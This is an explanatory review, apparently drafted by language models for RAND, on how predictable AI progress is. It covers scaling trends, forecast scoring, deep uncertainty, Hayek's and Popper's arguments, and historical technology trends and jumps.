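# How predictable is AI development? Known trends and unknown next steps

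## What does it mean to predict AI development, and when is uncertainty deep?

AI forecasting is the attempt to predict how fast AI systems will improve, what they will be able to do by a given date, and how this will affect everyone else. Governments, investors, academics and AI companies all do it. Some of the quantities they track have followed regular curves for years. It is harder to predict which ability will appear next and when, and people who agree about the curves often disagree sharply about this.

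### Basic terms

A *model* is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers find these numbers through *training* rather than setting them by hand. The program makes a prediction about an example, an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it, and the cycle repeats an enormous number of times. In a language model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the examples are mostly text and the program predicts the next word or piece of a word. *Training loss* measures how bad these predictions are, so lower is better.

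*Compute* is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. *Frontier models*, the most capable at a given time, use a great deal of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) estimates that their training compute has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. (Language models drafted most of this review for RAND, an American research organisation, and people directed and checked the work.) A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks for scoring models. MMLU, a well-known benchmark from 2020, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly.

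### Rates, levels and next steps

A forecast of a *rate* describes how one quantity changes with another, or with time, and doesn't predict a particular event. The standard AI example is that training loss falls smoothly as compute grows. Researchers have fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, to this relationship, and the fit has held as compute grew by several orders of magnitude.

A forecast of a *measured level by a date* gives the value of a chosen measure on a chosen day, such as the best score on some benchmark at the end of the year. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected some model to score at least 60% by 2030 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate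 forecasts, mostly on political and economic questions.

A *next step* is a particular, datable development, such as an AI proving a named conjecture this year. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and policy. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. A question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), requires the AI to operate independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result, so an event could satisfy the panel's question but not this one.

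Predicting rates well does not automatically let a forecaster predict levels. The loss curve shows how loss changes with compute, not with time, so a forecaster who wants a date must also predict how much compute developers will buy. Over five years, compute grows about 1,000-fold if it increases fourfold each year, and nearly 7,800-fold if it increases sixfold. The forecaster must then convert the lower loss into a higher benchmark score, using a separate relationship that has its own errors.

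Predicting the overall level of AI performance also doesn't tell us which specific problem AI will solve next. A benchmark score is an average over many tasks, so a forecaster can get the score right while being wrong about a large share of the individual tasks, because the mistakes cancel. Mistakes can't cancel in a forecast about a single mathematical conjecture. It may be settled by one unexpected trick, or remain open for reasons that nobody understands until someone has the proof. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a RAND study of long-term planning, makes a similar point about technology in general. Analysts may be unable to say which new technology will dominate in the coming decades, yet they can describe the familiar pattern by which any successful one will spread. The economist Friedrich Hayek called this kind of forecast pattern prediction.

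Conversely, someone who names the right conjecture and the right year may have been lucky, and the correct prediction reveals little about the pace of the field. Forecasting skill also may not carry over to a new subject. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about elections and wars, but the Forecasting Research Institute found that both they and domain experts had underestimated AI progress on three benchmarks, including MMLU.

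### How to score a forecast

No single outcome can refute a probability between 0 and 100%, so scoring a forecaster requires many forecasts. *Calibration* is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About 70% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 70% occur. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier checked the calibration of 85 rain forecasts made at the US Weather Bureau. It rained more often when the forecasters gave rain a higher chance, so they clearly had some skill. But they were overconfident, because it rained only about half the time when they put the chance at 80% or more.

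For dates and quantities, forecasters usually give an interval. On the Metaculus question, the median date was December 2035, and the middle half of the distribution ran from before 2030 to August 2045. An interval covering the middle half should contain the true answer half the time, and a 90% interval should contain it nine times in ten. If a forecaster's 90% intervals contain the answer only six times in ten, they are too narrow.

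Calibration alone is too easy to achieve. If it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every morning has perfect calibration and is no help to anyone deciding about an umbrella. Brier's remedy was a score that also credits the ability to tell one day from another. In the form now usual in forecasting research, as *AIA Forecaster* (2025) sets it out, the cost of a single forecast is

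(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the average cost over all the questions, so lower is better. An event given 20% that happens costs (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. Had the forecaster said 80%, the cost would have been (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens, which makes 0.25 a natural baseline for ignorance.

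Brier's original version added the errors on both outcomes, rain and no rain, so it ran from 0 to 2. In his example of ten forecasts with three rainy days, forecasting 30% every day scored 0.42, while the actual forecasts, which varied, scored 0.19. On the modern scale, which is half as large, these scores are 0.21 and about 0.10.

The squared error has a further property, and it was Brier's main reason for proposing it. Earlier scoring systems had tempted forecasters to state something other than what they believed in order to do well. Suppose that the forecaster believes the chance to be q but states p. The cost to expect is then

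q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on what the forecaster states. The term before it is zero only when p equals q, so the forecaster does best by stating their honest belief.

Judging a forecaster's calibration requires questions whose answers become known, preferably many of them. A forecaster can build a record on benchmark scores within a year or two, but artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Sarma and colleagues define as systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level, would arrive only once. They note that a forecaster who is well calibrated on short-range, well-specified questions may not be well calibrated on a vaguer, long-range one.

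### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight argued that the everyday word "risk" covers two quite different situations. He kept the word *risk* for cases where people can measure the chance of an event. He held that this is hardly uncertainty at all, because a business with enough similar ventures can treat its losses as a regular cost, much as an insurer does. He used *uncertainty* only for cases where the chance cannot be measured. For example, the owner of a hundred thousand computer chips can budget for the share that will fail next year, but has no comparable set of past cases from which to calculate the chance that a new training method will make those chips obsolete.

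Knight's distinction holds even though people can always give a probability if asked at what odds they would bet. That probability describes the person's belief, and two reasonable people may hold very different beliefs with no data that would show whose is more accurate.

Lempert, Popper and Bankes call uncertainty *deep* when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the right model of the forces that shape the future, the probabilities to put on its uncertain quantities, or how to value the possible outcomes. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, a later summary by Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), mentions only the model and the probabilities. The older definition is more useful for AI, where much of the disagreement is over values.

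Researchers broadly share a model of how training loss responds to compute, but not of where this leads. Sarma and colleagues describe "scaling maximalists", who expect more compute, incremental improvements to present designs and AI's own help with research to produce AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s. "Paradigm shift advocates" think the present approach needs substantial new ideas first, which puts the date anywhere from the 2030s to after 2050. "Economic skeptics" may accept a short timetable for the technology and still expect the economy to change slowly. Some of this disagreement is verbal, since people mean different things by AGI. But Sarma and colleagues report that large differences remain even between people with similar training, in the same organisations, looking at the same data, so AI development meets the condition that experts disagree about the model.

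Experts also disagree about probabilities, at least over longer horizons. On the panel's question about Millennium Prize Problems, a quarter of the experts put the chance by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. If the question resolves as yes, an expert who said 81% will get a Brier score of 0.04 and one who said 30% will get 0.49 (lower is better). Discussion often fails to resolve such disagreements. Sarma and colleagues cite a tournament on threats to human survival in which superforecasters and domain experts still disagreed substantially about AI after months of structured debate. They also report that framing a question differently, under the same definition, can move survey answers by ten to fifteen years, which suggests that respondents don't have a settled probability in mind. Disagreement about probabilities is much weaker for short-range questions. Metaculus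 has a good record of calibration on those, and a forecast of next month's best benchmark score is closer to what Knight called risk than to what he called uncertainty.

People would disagree about values even if they accepted the same forecast. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers a treaty, from the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under which states would halt work that materially advances towards superintelligent AI. Wrongly refusing the treaty would lead to human extinction, while a country that wrongly halted would forgo economic, military, scientific and medical benefits and might fall behind others that did not sign or did not comply. A better forecast cannot settle how much certain benefit is worth giving up to avoid a possible extinction. This third condition, disagreement about values, therefore bears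 more on decisions about AI than on predictions of its development.

People make numerical forecasts about these questions even when uncertainty is deep, and such forecasts can at least be scored. The expert panel collects forecasts every month, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a round in which the panelists forecast when AGI will arrive. Tetlock and Karger's reason for collecting forecasts is that public debate about AI is full of bold claims and rarely produces a precise forecast that could turn out false.

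The opposing worry is about how people use the number afterwards. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) argues that relying on predictions under deep uncertainty can undermine trust and hinder good decisions. The 2003 study describes one way this happens. When the evidence leaves room for many probabilities, interested parties pick the ones that favour the policy they already wanted. Both positions seem right, and they are compatible. Writing down a probability so that others can check it later is fairly harmless, but it is dangerous to build a plan that works only if the probability is correct. Planners have developed other methods for such cases.

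### How a trend can fail

Many AI forecasts are *extrapolations*, meaning they extend a trend beyond the data used to fit it. When actual results depart from the trend, how they depart matters a great deal.

One possibility is a *discontinuity*, a jump in level in which a single development brings at once the progress that the earlier trend would have taken many years to bring. For example, the AI evaluation organisation METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task. Sarma and colleagues report that the time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. A new model with a horizon a thousand times longer than the last one's would deliver about ten doublings, or nearly six years of the trend, at once. Growth might then continue at the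 old pace from the higher level.

When a trend changes slope, the quantity continues from its current level without a jump, but at a lastingly different rate. The time horizon grows about elevenfold in two years if it doubles every seven months, and 64-fold if it doubles every four. The two paths are hard to tell apart early on, when one unusually good model could be either the start of a faster trend or scatter around the old one. By the time the difference is obvious, forecasts from the old slope are already far off. Sarma and colleagues note signs of acceleration, and project that AI agents able to carry out week-long projects will arrive in the late 2020s on the older trend, or as early as late 2026 or early 2027 on the faster one.

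The remaining failure is in the measure itself, which can stop tracking progress even though progress continues as before. GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, close to the roughly 90% of human experts. Many frontier models then scored in the high 80s, and the benchmark could barely distinguish them. This is called *saturation*, and a forecaster who looked only at MMLU would have thought AI progress had almost stopped.

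Measures can also overstate ability. If test questions leak into the training data, a model may score well by recalling them. In one experiment that Sarma and colleagues cite, GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options from MMLU 57% of the time. Developers who target a benchmark can also raise scores more than they raise the ability it is meant to measure. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The usual check is a second, independent test. If scores stay flat on MMLU while they rise on newer and harder questions, the problem is probably with MMLU.

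## Can a pattern be known when its next step is not?

An economist can understand how prices form in a market without being able to predict any of next year's prices. In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge*, Hayek (1974) compared this position to watching a ball game between players of about equal skill. A spectator who knows the rules of various games soon recognises the pattern of this one and can predict what kinds of move will follow. Predicting the result would require far more information, such as the state of every player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles at each moment, which no spectator can find out.

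### Why complex systems allow only patterns

A pattern in this sense is like an equation with blanks in it, a comparison from Hayek's *The theory of complex phenomena* (1964). For example, the equation

N = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

describes every quantity N that doubles steadily over time t. Filling in the starting value N₀ and the doubling time T picks out one particular curve. Someone who cannot fill them in still knows that equal periods of time will multiply the quantity by equal factors. In many fields, Hayek argued, scientists may never obtain the numbers, and the equation with its blanks is then the end product of their work. Such a prediction can still be wrong. A mineralogist who says that the crystals of a certain mineral are hexagonal has not described any individual crystal, but a cubic one would refute the claim.

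Physicists can usually find the values they need because their laws involve few variables. They can also handle some systems with very many parts, such as a gas, because only the averages matter. Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation called this *unorganised complexity*. In *organised complexity*, the outcome also depends on how the individual parts are connected, so averages cannot replace facts about those parts. Hayek put markets in this group. Each price reflects what many buyers and sellers know about their own circumstances, and no observer can gather all of that knowledge. Hayek had earlier given the example of a population of computers. An observer can learn little from statistics about them without knowing the code they run.

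Hayek's best example was the theory of evolution by natural selection. Organisms vary, their offspring inherit some of the variations, and those that help their bearers reproduce become more common. Hayek called this an *explanation of the principle*. It applies to every species, but nobody can use it to predict which species will appear, because that depends on mutations, climates and accidents too numerous to list. The theory still lets biologists predict that heavy use of a new antibiotic will favour resistant strains, even though they cannot say which mutation will protect a bacterium against it.

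Philosophers of biology now defend similar models, and *Hypothetical Pattern Explanations in Economic Science* (Hands, 2018) connects their work to Hayek's. One of their examples is the Hawk-Dove model, a mathematical game in which animals of the same species compete for a resource. The model shows how selection acting on individuals could produce animals that often hold back instead of fighting to the death. It does not explain any actual fight, because it leaves out differences in fighting ability and much else.

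Hands also reports a less favourable view from the philosopher Alkistis Elliott-Graves, who studies biological invasions. People managing an invasion need to know whether a particular organism will take over a particular environment. In her view, a general framework covering all invasions is of little help to them, and its predictions may well be ambiguous or misleading, partly because invasions differ so much from each other. An Airbus A380 is complex too, but engineers can model it because every A380 is much like the next.

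Whether knowing the pattern is enough therefore depends on the decision being made. A company deciding how many data centres to build may need only the overall rate of AI progress, but a hospital deciding how many radiologists to train needs to know when AI will gain a particular ability.

### Missing data and missing theory

Hayek mostly blamed missing data for scientists' inability to make precise predictions. In his account, a scientist may have the complete equation but lack the numbers to put into it. Scheall, in *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, calls this the *data problem* and argues that Hayek's methodology also implies a *theory problem*. The equation may leave out some of the variables that matter, or the scientist may not know how they are connected. In that case, more measurement would not be enough for a precise prediction.

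Scheall places predictions on a scale from 0 to 1 according to how much they exclude. A prediction that excludes every possible event but one has degree 1. A complete theory with no data gives only a pattern prediction, which falls between 0 and 1. If the theory lacks a variable, its prediction loses part of the pattern, and if it lacks enough variables, its prediction excludes nothing and has degree 0. The scale cannot rank every pair of theories. For example, it gives no general answer to whether a complete theory with no data excludes more than an incomplete theory with plenty of data.

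The best-known AI trends are close to the reverse of Hayek's case, in which he had a theory of markets but lacked the numbers. Researchers who track time horizons have data and a doubling time that fits it, but nothing like a full theory of why task length should double at that rate. With such a theory, they could also work out how far conditions can change before the pattern breaks down, which they can't learn from a curve fitted to past data.

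Forecasters who do not know how much compute the next model will use can make progress by counting chips or asking developers. But counting chips more carefully will not help them predict a particular ability if nobody knows how a lower training loss produces it.

### Telling a useful pattern from an empty one

The drawback of predicting only a pattern is that the prediction is harder to refute, because it excludes fewer outcomes. Karl Popper, the philosopher who made refutability the mark of a scientific theory, preferred hypotheses that are easier to refute. Before any test, he favored the hypothesis that a planet's orbit is a circle over the hypothesis that it is an ellipse, because it takes fewer measurements to refute a circle. Hayek accepted less testability in return for understanding. He called pattern predictions a "second best" but insisted that they could turn out false.

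Hayek's own theory of unemployment shows how much testability he was giving up. He blamed unemployment on a mismatch between where people spend their money and where they work. He said it would count against the theory if wages rose generally, with a constant money supply, without causing unemployment. But he conceded that economists could not measure how far actual prices and wages were from those that would remove the mismatch, so they could not test the theory statistically.

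A forecaster who predicts a pattern should be able to name in advance a measure, a date and a range of results that would show the prediction to be wrong. That range should include some results that informed people think might well happen. Otherwise, the prediction has little or no content.

"AI will keep improving" fails this test. It doesn't specify a measure, so if scores on one benchmark stop rising, a defender can point to another. It doesn't specify a rate either, so it fits a doubling every four months or every ten years. Adding a measure and a date does not help much on its own. For example, "The best score ever recorded on this benchmark will be at least as high next year" has both, but it cannot be false because a record cannot fall.

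"This quantity will double every seven months" does much better, provided the forecaster says which quantity and for how long. Suppose the quantity is the 50% time horizon, the best model's horizon today is one hour, and the forecaster allows for an error of a factor of two either way. The trend gives just under 11 hours in two years, so the forecast excludes anything below about 5 hours or above about 22. It would be refuted if progress stalled and the horizon stayed at one hour, if the horizon doubled every year and reached 4 hours, or if it doubled every four months and reached 64. After only three months, though, all four paths give a horizon between 1 and 1.7 hours, well within the margin of error. The forecast therefore excludes many outcomes over two years but almost none over three months. Even over two years, it does not show which new tasks the models will have learned to do.

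A forecast like this can also become untestable after the fact. Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, points out that a forecast from a trend always assumes that conditions stay the same, and that nobody can be sure of knowing all the conditions. When a forecast fails, the forecaster can nearly always find a condition that changed, and so can defend almost any trend. Forecasters can avoid this by listing the important conditions beforehand, for example that training compute keeps growing at least fourfold a year.

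A prediction can pass the test and still be about the wrong thing. Hayek complained that social scientists treat things as important because they can measure them. He thought the theory that tied employment to total spending was false, even though it had the strongest statistical support of any theory of unemployment. Task length is easy to measure, but that is no evidence that it captures what employers or governments need to know about AI.

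### Popper's argument from the growth of knowledge

Hayek's argument is about facts that exist but that nobody can collect. Popper, his friend and colleague at the London School of Economics, was concerned with knowledge that does not exist yet. His target was *historicism*, by which he meant the belief that the main aim of social science is to predict history, and that it can do this by discovering the laws or trends behind it. Marxism was his leading example. The preface to his book *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) sums up the argument in five statements, which McDonough (2021) examines in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*:

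1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Therefore the basic aim of historicism is misconceived.

The first statement is hard to deny, and McDonough gives the discovery of antibiotics as an example. He illustrates the step to the third with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because population was growing and resources were limited. Malthus could not have known what later generations would learn about producing food. A prediction can also undermine itself by adding to what people know. Once Marx had published his account of how capitalism would collapse, capitalists could read it and change their practices.

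The third statement is too strong, since new knowledge may affect some parts of history much more than others. Popper corrected it a few lines later, writing that his argument refutes the prediction of historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them. AI development consists largely of new knowledge, so this correction does little to protect AI forecasts from his argument.

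The argument depends mostly on the second statement, and Popper gave two reasons for it. The informal one is that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". *Can we predict the future course of history?* illustrates this with the internet. If someone in 1957 had clearly understood what it would be and how it would work, that understanding would have been part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper admitted that this was not a logical proof. He offered a proof elsewhere, which is meant to show that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

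Even if that proof is sound, it does not rule out rougher forecasts. A teacher who has seen a student's last twenty marks can make a good guess at the next one, even though the student cannot know the answers to tomorrow's homework without working them out.

### Content, date, field and rate

Popper's argument works best for the content of a discovery that needs a new concept. *Unpredicatibility of the Future of Science. Against the Received Wisdom*, an essay from the University of Turku, quotes a version by the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. To predict the invention of a radically new concept, a forecaster has to say what the concept is, which means already inventing it. A physicist in 1900 could not have predicted that gravity would turn out to be the curvature of spacetime without already having much of Einstein's theory.

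Many discoveries do not need a new concept. In the 1840s John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier each used Newton's mechanics to calculate the position of an unknown planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Astronomers then found Neptune. The case also counts against an argument the Turku essay takes from the philosopher Maurice Finocchiaro, that nobody has enough reason to believe a theory implying an undiscovered fact until someone discovers that fact. Newton's theory already had ample support from other evidence before astronomers found Neptune. Mathematicians, too, can state a conjecture long before anyone can prove it.

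Popper's argument does not stop anyone from attaching a year and a probability to a discovery they can describe only in general terms. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* mentions that some people in the early twentieth century predicted television without understanding how to make a television set. Dates are still hard to predict because forecasters rarely know how many obstacles remain or how long each will take to overcome, though evidence can reduce that ignorance.

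Forecasters can also predict the field in which knowledge will grow, and even which question researchers will settle. In the Turku essay's example, funders don't know what an expensive fusion experiment will find, but they pay for it because they expect it to show whether fusion could be commercially useful.

Forecasting the *rate* of discovery requires even less knowledge of what will be discovered. Someone can predict how many open problems AI will solve next year without knowing any of the solutions. Popper's argument applies to the rate indirectly, because a new method might make the next hundred discoveries much easier, and nobody can describe that method in advance. But if such methods have arrived fairly steadily in the past, the existing trend already includes their effect. The forecast goes wrong when a method has an unusually large effect or arrives unusually early or late.

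Mises Wire objects to the second statement. If "future knowledge" means what people will know and we do not, then we lack it by definition, but this does not show that there will be any. Similarly, a professor cannot show that students will miss some exam questions by pointing out that nobody knows the answers they don't know. The article still predicts that knowledge will keep growing in unforeseen ways, because it always has. This seems right, and it means that the case for expecting surprises is itself an extrapolation from the past.

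The Turku essay objects more broadly that the standard arguments assume radical change in science, treat exact results as the most important thing to know about its future, and take predicting particular events as the goal. It proposes mapping many possible futures instead. That may be good advice, but it accepts Popper's conclusion more than it refutes it, since the essay grants that we cannot predict the future.

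### Conditional predictions, laws and trends

Popper thought that some social prediction was possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he considered the typical prediction in natural science to be *conditional*, with the form "if X happens, Y will happen". Astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally only because the solar system is isolated, stationary and repetitive, so they know that the conditions will hold. AI development depends on investment, chip supplies and laws, and it does not repeat in cycles. Scaling laws are conditional too, since they predict a lower training loss only if somebody buys the compute.

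Even Popper's followers disagree about how much conditional prediction his views allow. Brett Hall denies that anyone can predict results where human beings are involved. *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?* argues against Hall and cites Popper's advice to compare the results obtained with the results expected. A reformer who follows this advice must expect a particular result.

Popper trusted trends much less than laws. A law holds everywhere and always, while a trend is a fact about one period of history and may reverse when its causes change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepted that trends exist and that watching them can be useful, but he criticised historicists for being unable to imagine the conditions under which their favourite trend would end.

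*Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* uses this distinction to criticise forecasts of advanced AI. The post replies to Max Daniel of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, who had argued that predicting AI differs from predicting the climate only in degree. Daniel said that forecasters in both fields can use trends conditionally, for instance by estimating what it would cost to buy as much compute as a human brain uses if Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, continued. The post answers that AI forecasts rest on trends, which do stop, unlike the physical laws behind climate predictions.

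This contrast is partly right but overstated. A projection of the temperature in 2100 also needs a figure for emissions, which cannot be derived from physics. The same post calls the prediction of AGI within fifty years completely nonsensical, which does not follow from Popper's argument. The prediction may be vague or poorly supported, but it gives a date for an ability without describing the discoveries that would produce it.

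Other defences of Popper are more modest. *Revisiting Popper* (2009) holds that Popper misread Marx, but agrees that sociology and economics cannot provide general theories that predict large historical changes. McDonough concludes that Popper's argument works against theories of history that claim to be scientific, as Marx's did, but not against Oswald Spengler's more intuitive account of the decline of civilisations.

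Logic alone therefore rules out little beyond fully describing a radically new idea before anyone has had it. Hayek's obstacle is practical, and its size varies from case to case. Neither argument shows how much AI progress depends on radically new ideas. If most progress comes from more compute and many small improvements, the surprises may largely average out, and a doubling time could hold for years even though nobody foresaw any of the individual steps. If progress depends on a few breakthroughs, the trend could break when one arrives early or fails to arrive. The history of other technologies provides some evidence about which case is closer to the truth.

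## How often does a technology jump off its trend?

In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years. Researchers now use the name *Moore's law* for any technology whose cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year:

cost = c₀ × e^(−rt)

Here c₀ is the starting cost, r is the yearly rate of decline and t is the number of years. For solar panels, r has been about 0.10 since 1980, so their cost has halved roughly every seven years.

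Theodore Wright had proposed a different law in 1936, after studying aircraft production. Under *Wright's law*, cost depends on x, the total number of units that manufacturers have ever made:

cost = b × x^(−w)

Under Wright's law, each doubling of cumulative production, x, multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). If w is 0.32, cost falls by 20% with every doubling. The usual explanation is that people learn by making things. If that is right, a government can make a technology cheaper sooner by buying more of it, whereas under Moore's law cost depends only on the date. But to predict when cost will reach a given level, a forecaster using Wright's law must also predict production, much as one using an AI scaling law must predict compute.

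Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six laws of this kind on 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They used *hindcasting*, fitting each law to the data up to some past year and checking its forecasts against what happened next. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A law combining the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the final comparison.

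Moore's and Wright's laws did about equally well because production of most of these technologies also grew exponentially. When total production grows at a steady rate g, the two laws are equivalent, with w = r/g. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that the two laws' errors usually had the same sign and a similar size. Data like these therefore can't show whether production drives costs down. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws, and the most predictable products included beer, sodium and aluminium.

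### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of such forecasts should be. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, is a random walk with drift:

y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + n

The drift μ is the same every year, and a forecaster can estimate it from past data. The shock n is random, with standard deviation K, and nobody can predict it. Shocks are permanent, so a bad year raises the starting point for every later year. The model makes a pattern prediction in Hayek's sense, but with a margin of error.

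Suppose a forecaster averages the last m yearly changes to estimate the drift, then extends it t years from the latest cost. The forecast can go wrong because t new shocks accumulate, which contributes tK² to the expected squared error. It can also go wrong because the estimated drift is slightly off. That mistake has a variance of K²/m, and it grows in proportion to t, so it contributes t²K²/m. The typical error in the logarithm of cost is therefore

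K × √(t + t²/m)

With K = 0.2 and m = 10, the error after one year is 0.2 × √1.1, or about 0.21, so the cost is typically within a factor of 1.2 of the forecast. After ten years the error is 0.2 × √20, or about 0.89, which is a factor of 2.4. If the cost has been falling at a rate of 0.10 a year, the forecast for ten years' time is 37% of today's cost, with a typical range from 15% to 90%. The chance of some decline is about 87%, but its size is very uncertain.

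In this example, the two sources of error are equal at ten years. Beyond that, uncertainty about the true rate adds more error than future shocks do, so a short record is a poor basis for a long forecast. The forecaster usually has to estimate K from the same data too, which multiplies the expected squared error, measured relative to the estimated noise, by (m − 1)/(m − 3). This raises the two forecast errors to about 0.24 and 1.01.

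Farmer and Lafond tested the model with 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, each looking up to 20 years ahead and using only the previous five yearly changes. The errors grew with time much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, apparently because shocks tend to persist, so an unusually good year is more likely after another good year. Adding one number for this persistence, the same for all technologies, made the model fit well across all 20 years. However, they chose that number to match the errors, and estimates from the individual cost records were much smaller. Progress also seemed slightly slower than forecast at the longest horizons.

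Allowing for persistence makes a large difference to the estimated probability of unlikely outcomes. Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5% chance that solar panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. The simplest formula, with the same drift and noise but no persistence, gives about 1%.

Forecasts based on longer records were better, which suggests that rates of improvement were fairly stable. Technologies that improved faster were less predictable. The logarithm of the cost of milk fell by 0.02 a year, with noise of 0.02. For transistors, the figures were 0.50 and 0.24, and for DNA sequencing, 0.84 and 0.83.

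### Jumps

Under this model, a technology almost never makes centuries of progress in a single year, but a few have. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group expanded until 2020, collected such cases to judge how likely a jump in AI is. The researchers gathered about ninety suggestions of abrupt progress, some from social media and a bounty, and others from searching Google Images for graphs with sudden jumps (AI Impacts, 2019). They then chose trends for which they could find data.

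The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a technology has been improving by two units a year and stands at 600, and five years later a new device reaches 800. That 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. They also judged whether each jump was a clear break from the earlier trend, because a point far from the trend line means little if the earlier data were scattered.

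Researchers examined 38 trends and found that 20 had at least one jump of more than ten years. Twelve had a clear jump of more than a hundred years. Even in this sample, which the researchers had picked because it was likely to contain jumps, such large, clear jumps accounted for only 14% of progress in the average trend. Most progress came in smaller steps, which makes surprises more likely to average out.

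Nuclear weapons were the most extreme of the clear jumps. Over about a thousand years, chemists had raised the power of explosives from roughly half to twice that of the same weight of TNT. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 was about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* counts this jump as about 7,000 years of progress.

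Superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance, made a smaller jump. Until the mid-1980s, physicists thought the accepted theory ruled out superconductivity much above 30 kelvin (about −243°C). In 1987 researchers found a material that superconducted above 90 kelvin, a gain that would have taken 140 years at the earlier rate of progress. The record temperature then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, compared with 0.41 before the jump.

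The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, shows how gradual progress can produce a jump. Aeroplanes had been improving for years, but they could not affect the record for the fastest ocean crossing until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The first to succeed averaged about four times the speed of the best liner. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes a similar threshold for intercontinental missiles. A missile that is unpowered for most of its flight has to travel very fast to cross an ocean at all. Someone who had followed the speed of rockets could therefore have predicted a jump in the record for delivering weapons across the Atlantic, which could not have been predicted from the record alone.

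Jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a forecaster who sees a jump should not assume that the old rate will resume.

### Trends that flattened

AI Impacts looked only for progress that came early, so its figures do not show how often trends stall. One well-documented stall is in the clock speed of computer processors, the number of cycles they run each second. *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022) reports that clock speed rose 200-fold between 1986 and 2003, which means it doubled about every 2.2 years. In 2005 the semiconductor industry's forecasting group, which had a very good record, predicted speeds above 12 gigahertz by 2009. The group cut that forecast drastically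 in 2007, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *The MANYCORE Revolution* (2009).

The cause was heat. As transistors shrank, engineers could lower the voltage, so a chip with more and faster transistors used no more power. Once the transistors became small enough, too much current leaked through them for engineers to keep lowering the voltage. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) dates the breakdown to around 2006 and puts the practical limit on clock speed at about 4 gigahertz.

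Transistor counts kept growing, however, and manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors, called *cores*, on each chip. Forecasts of transistors per chip stayed accurate, but by 2006 a single core was nearly three times slower than the old trend in speed implied. Software that could use only one core missed most of the benefit until programmers rewrote it.

The aircraft speed record rose faster for a time before it stopped rising. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* shows that it rose by an average of 16 miles per hour a year until 1956, when a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, raised it by as much as 19 years of progress at that rate. From then until 1965 it rose by an average of 129 mph a year. When AI Impacts compiled its data in 2019, the latest record was from 1976. If the record had kept rising at its 1956–1965 rate, it would have gained almost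 7,000 mph more by 2019.

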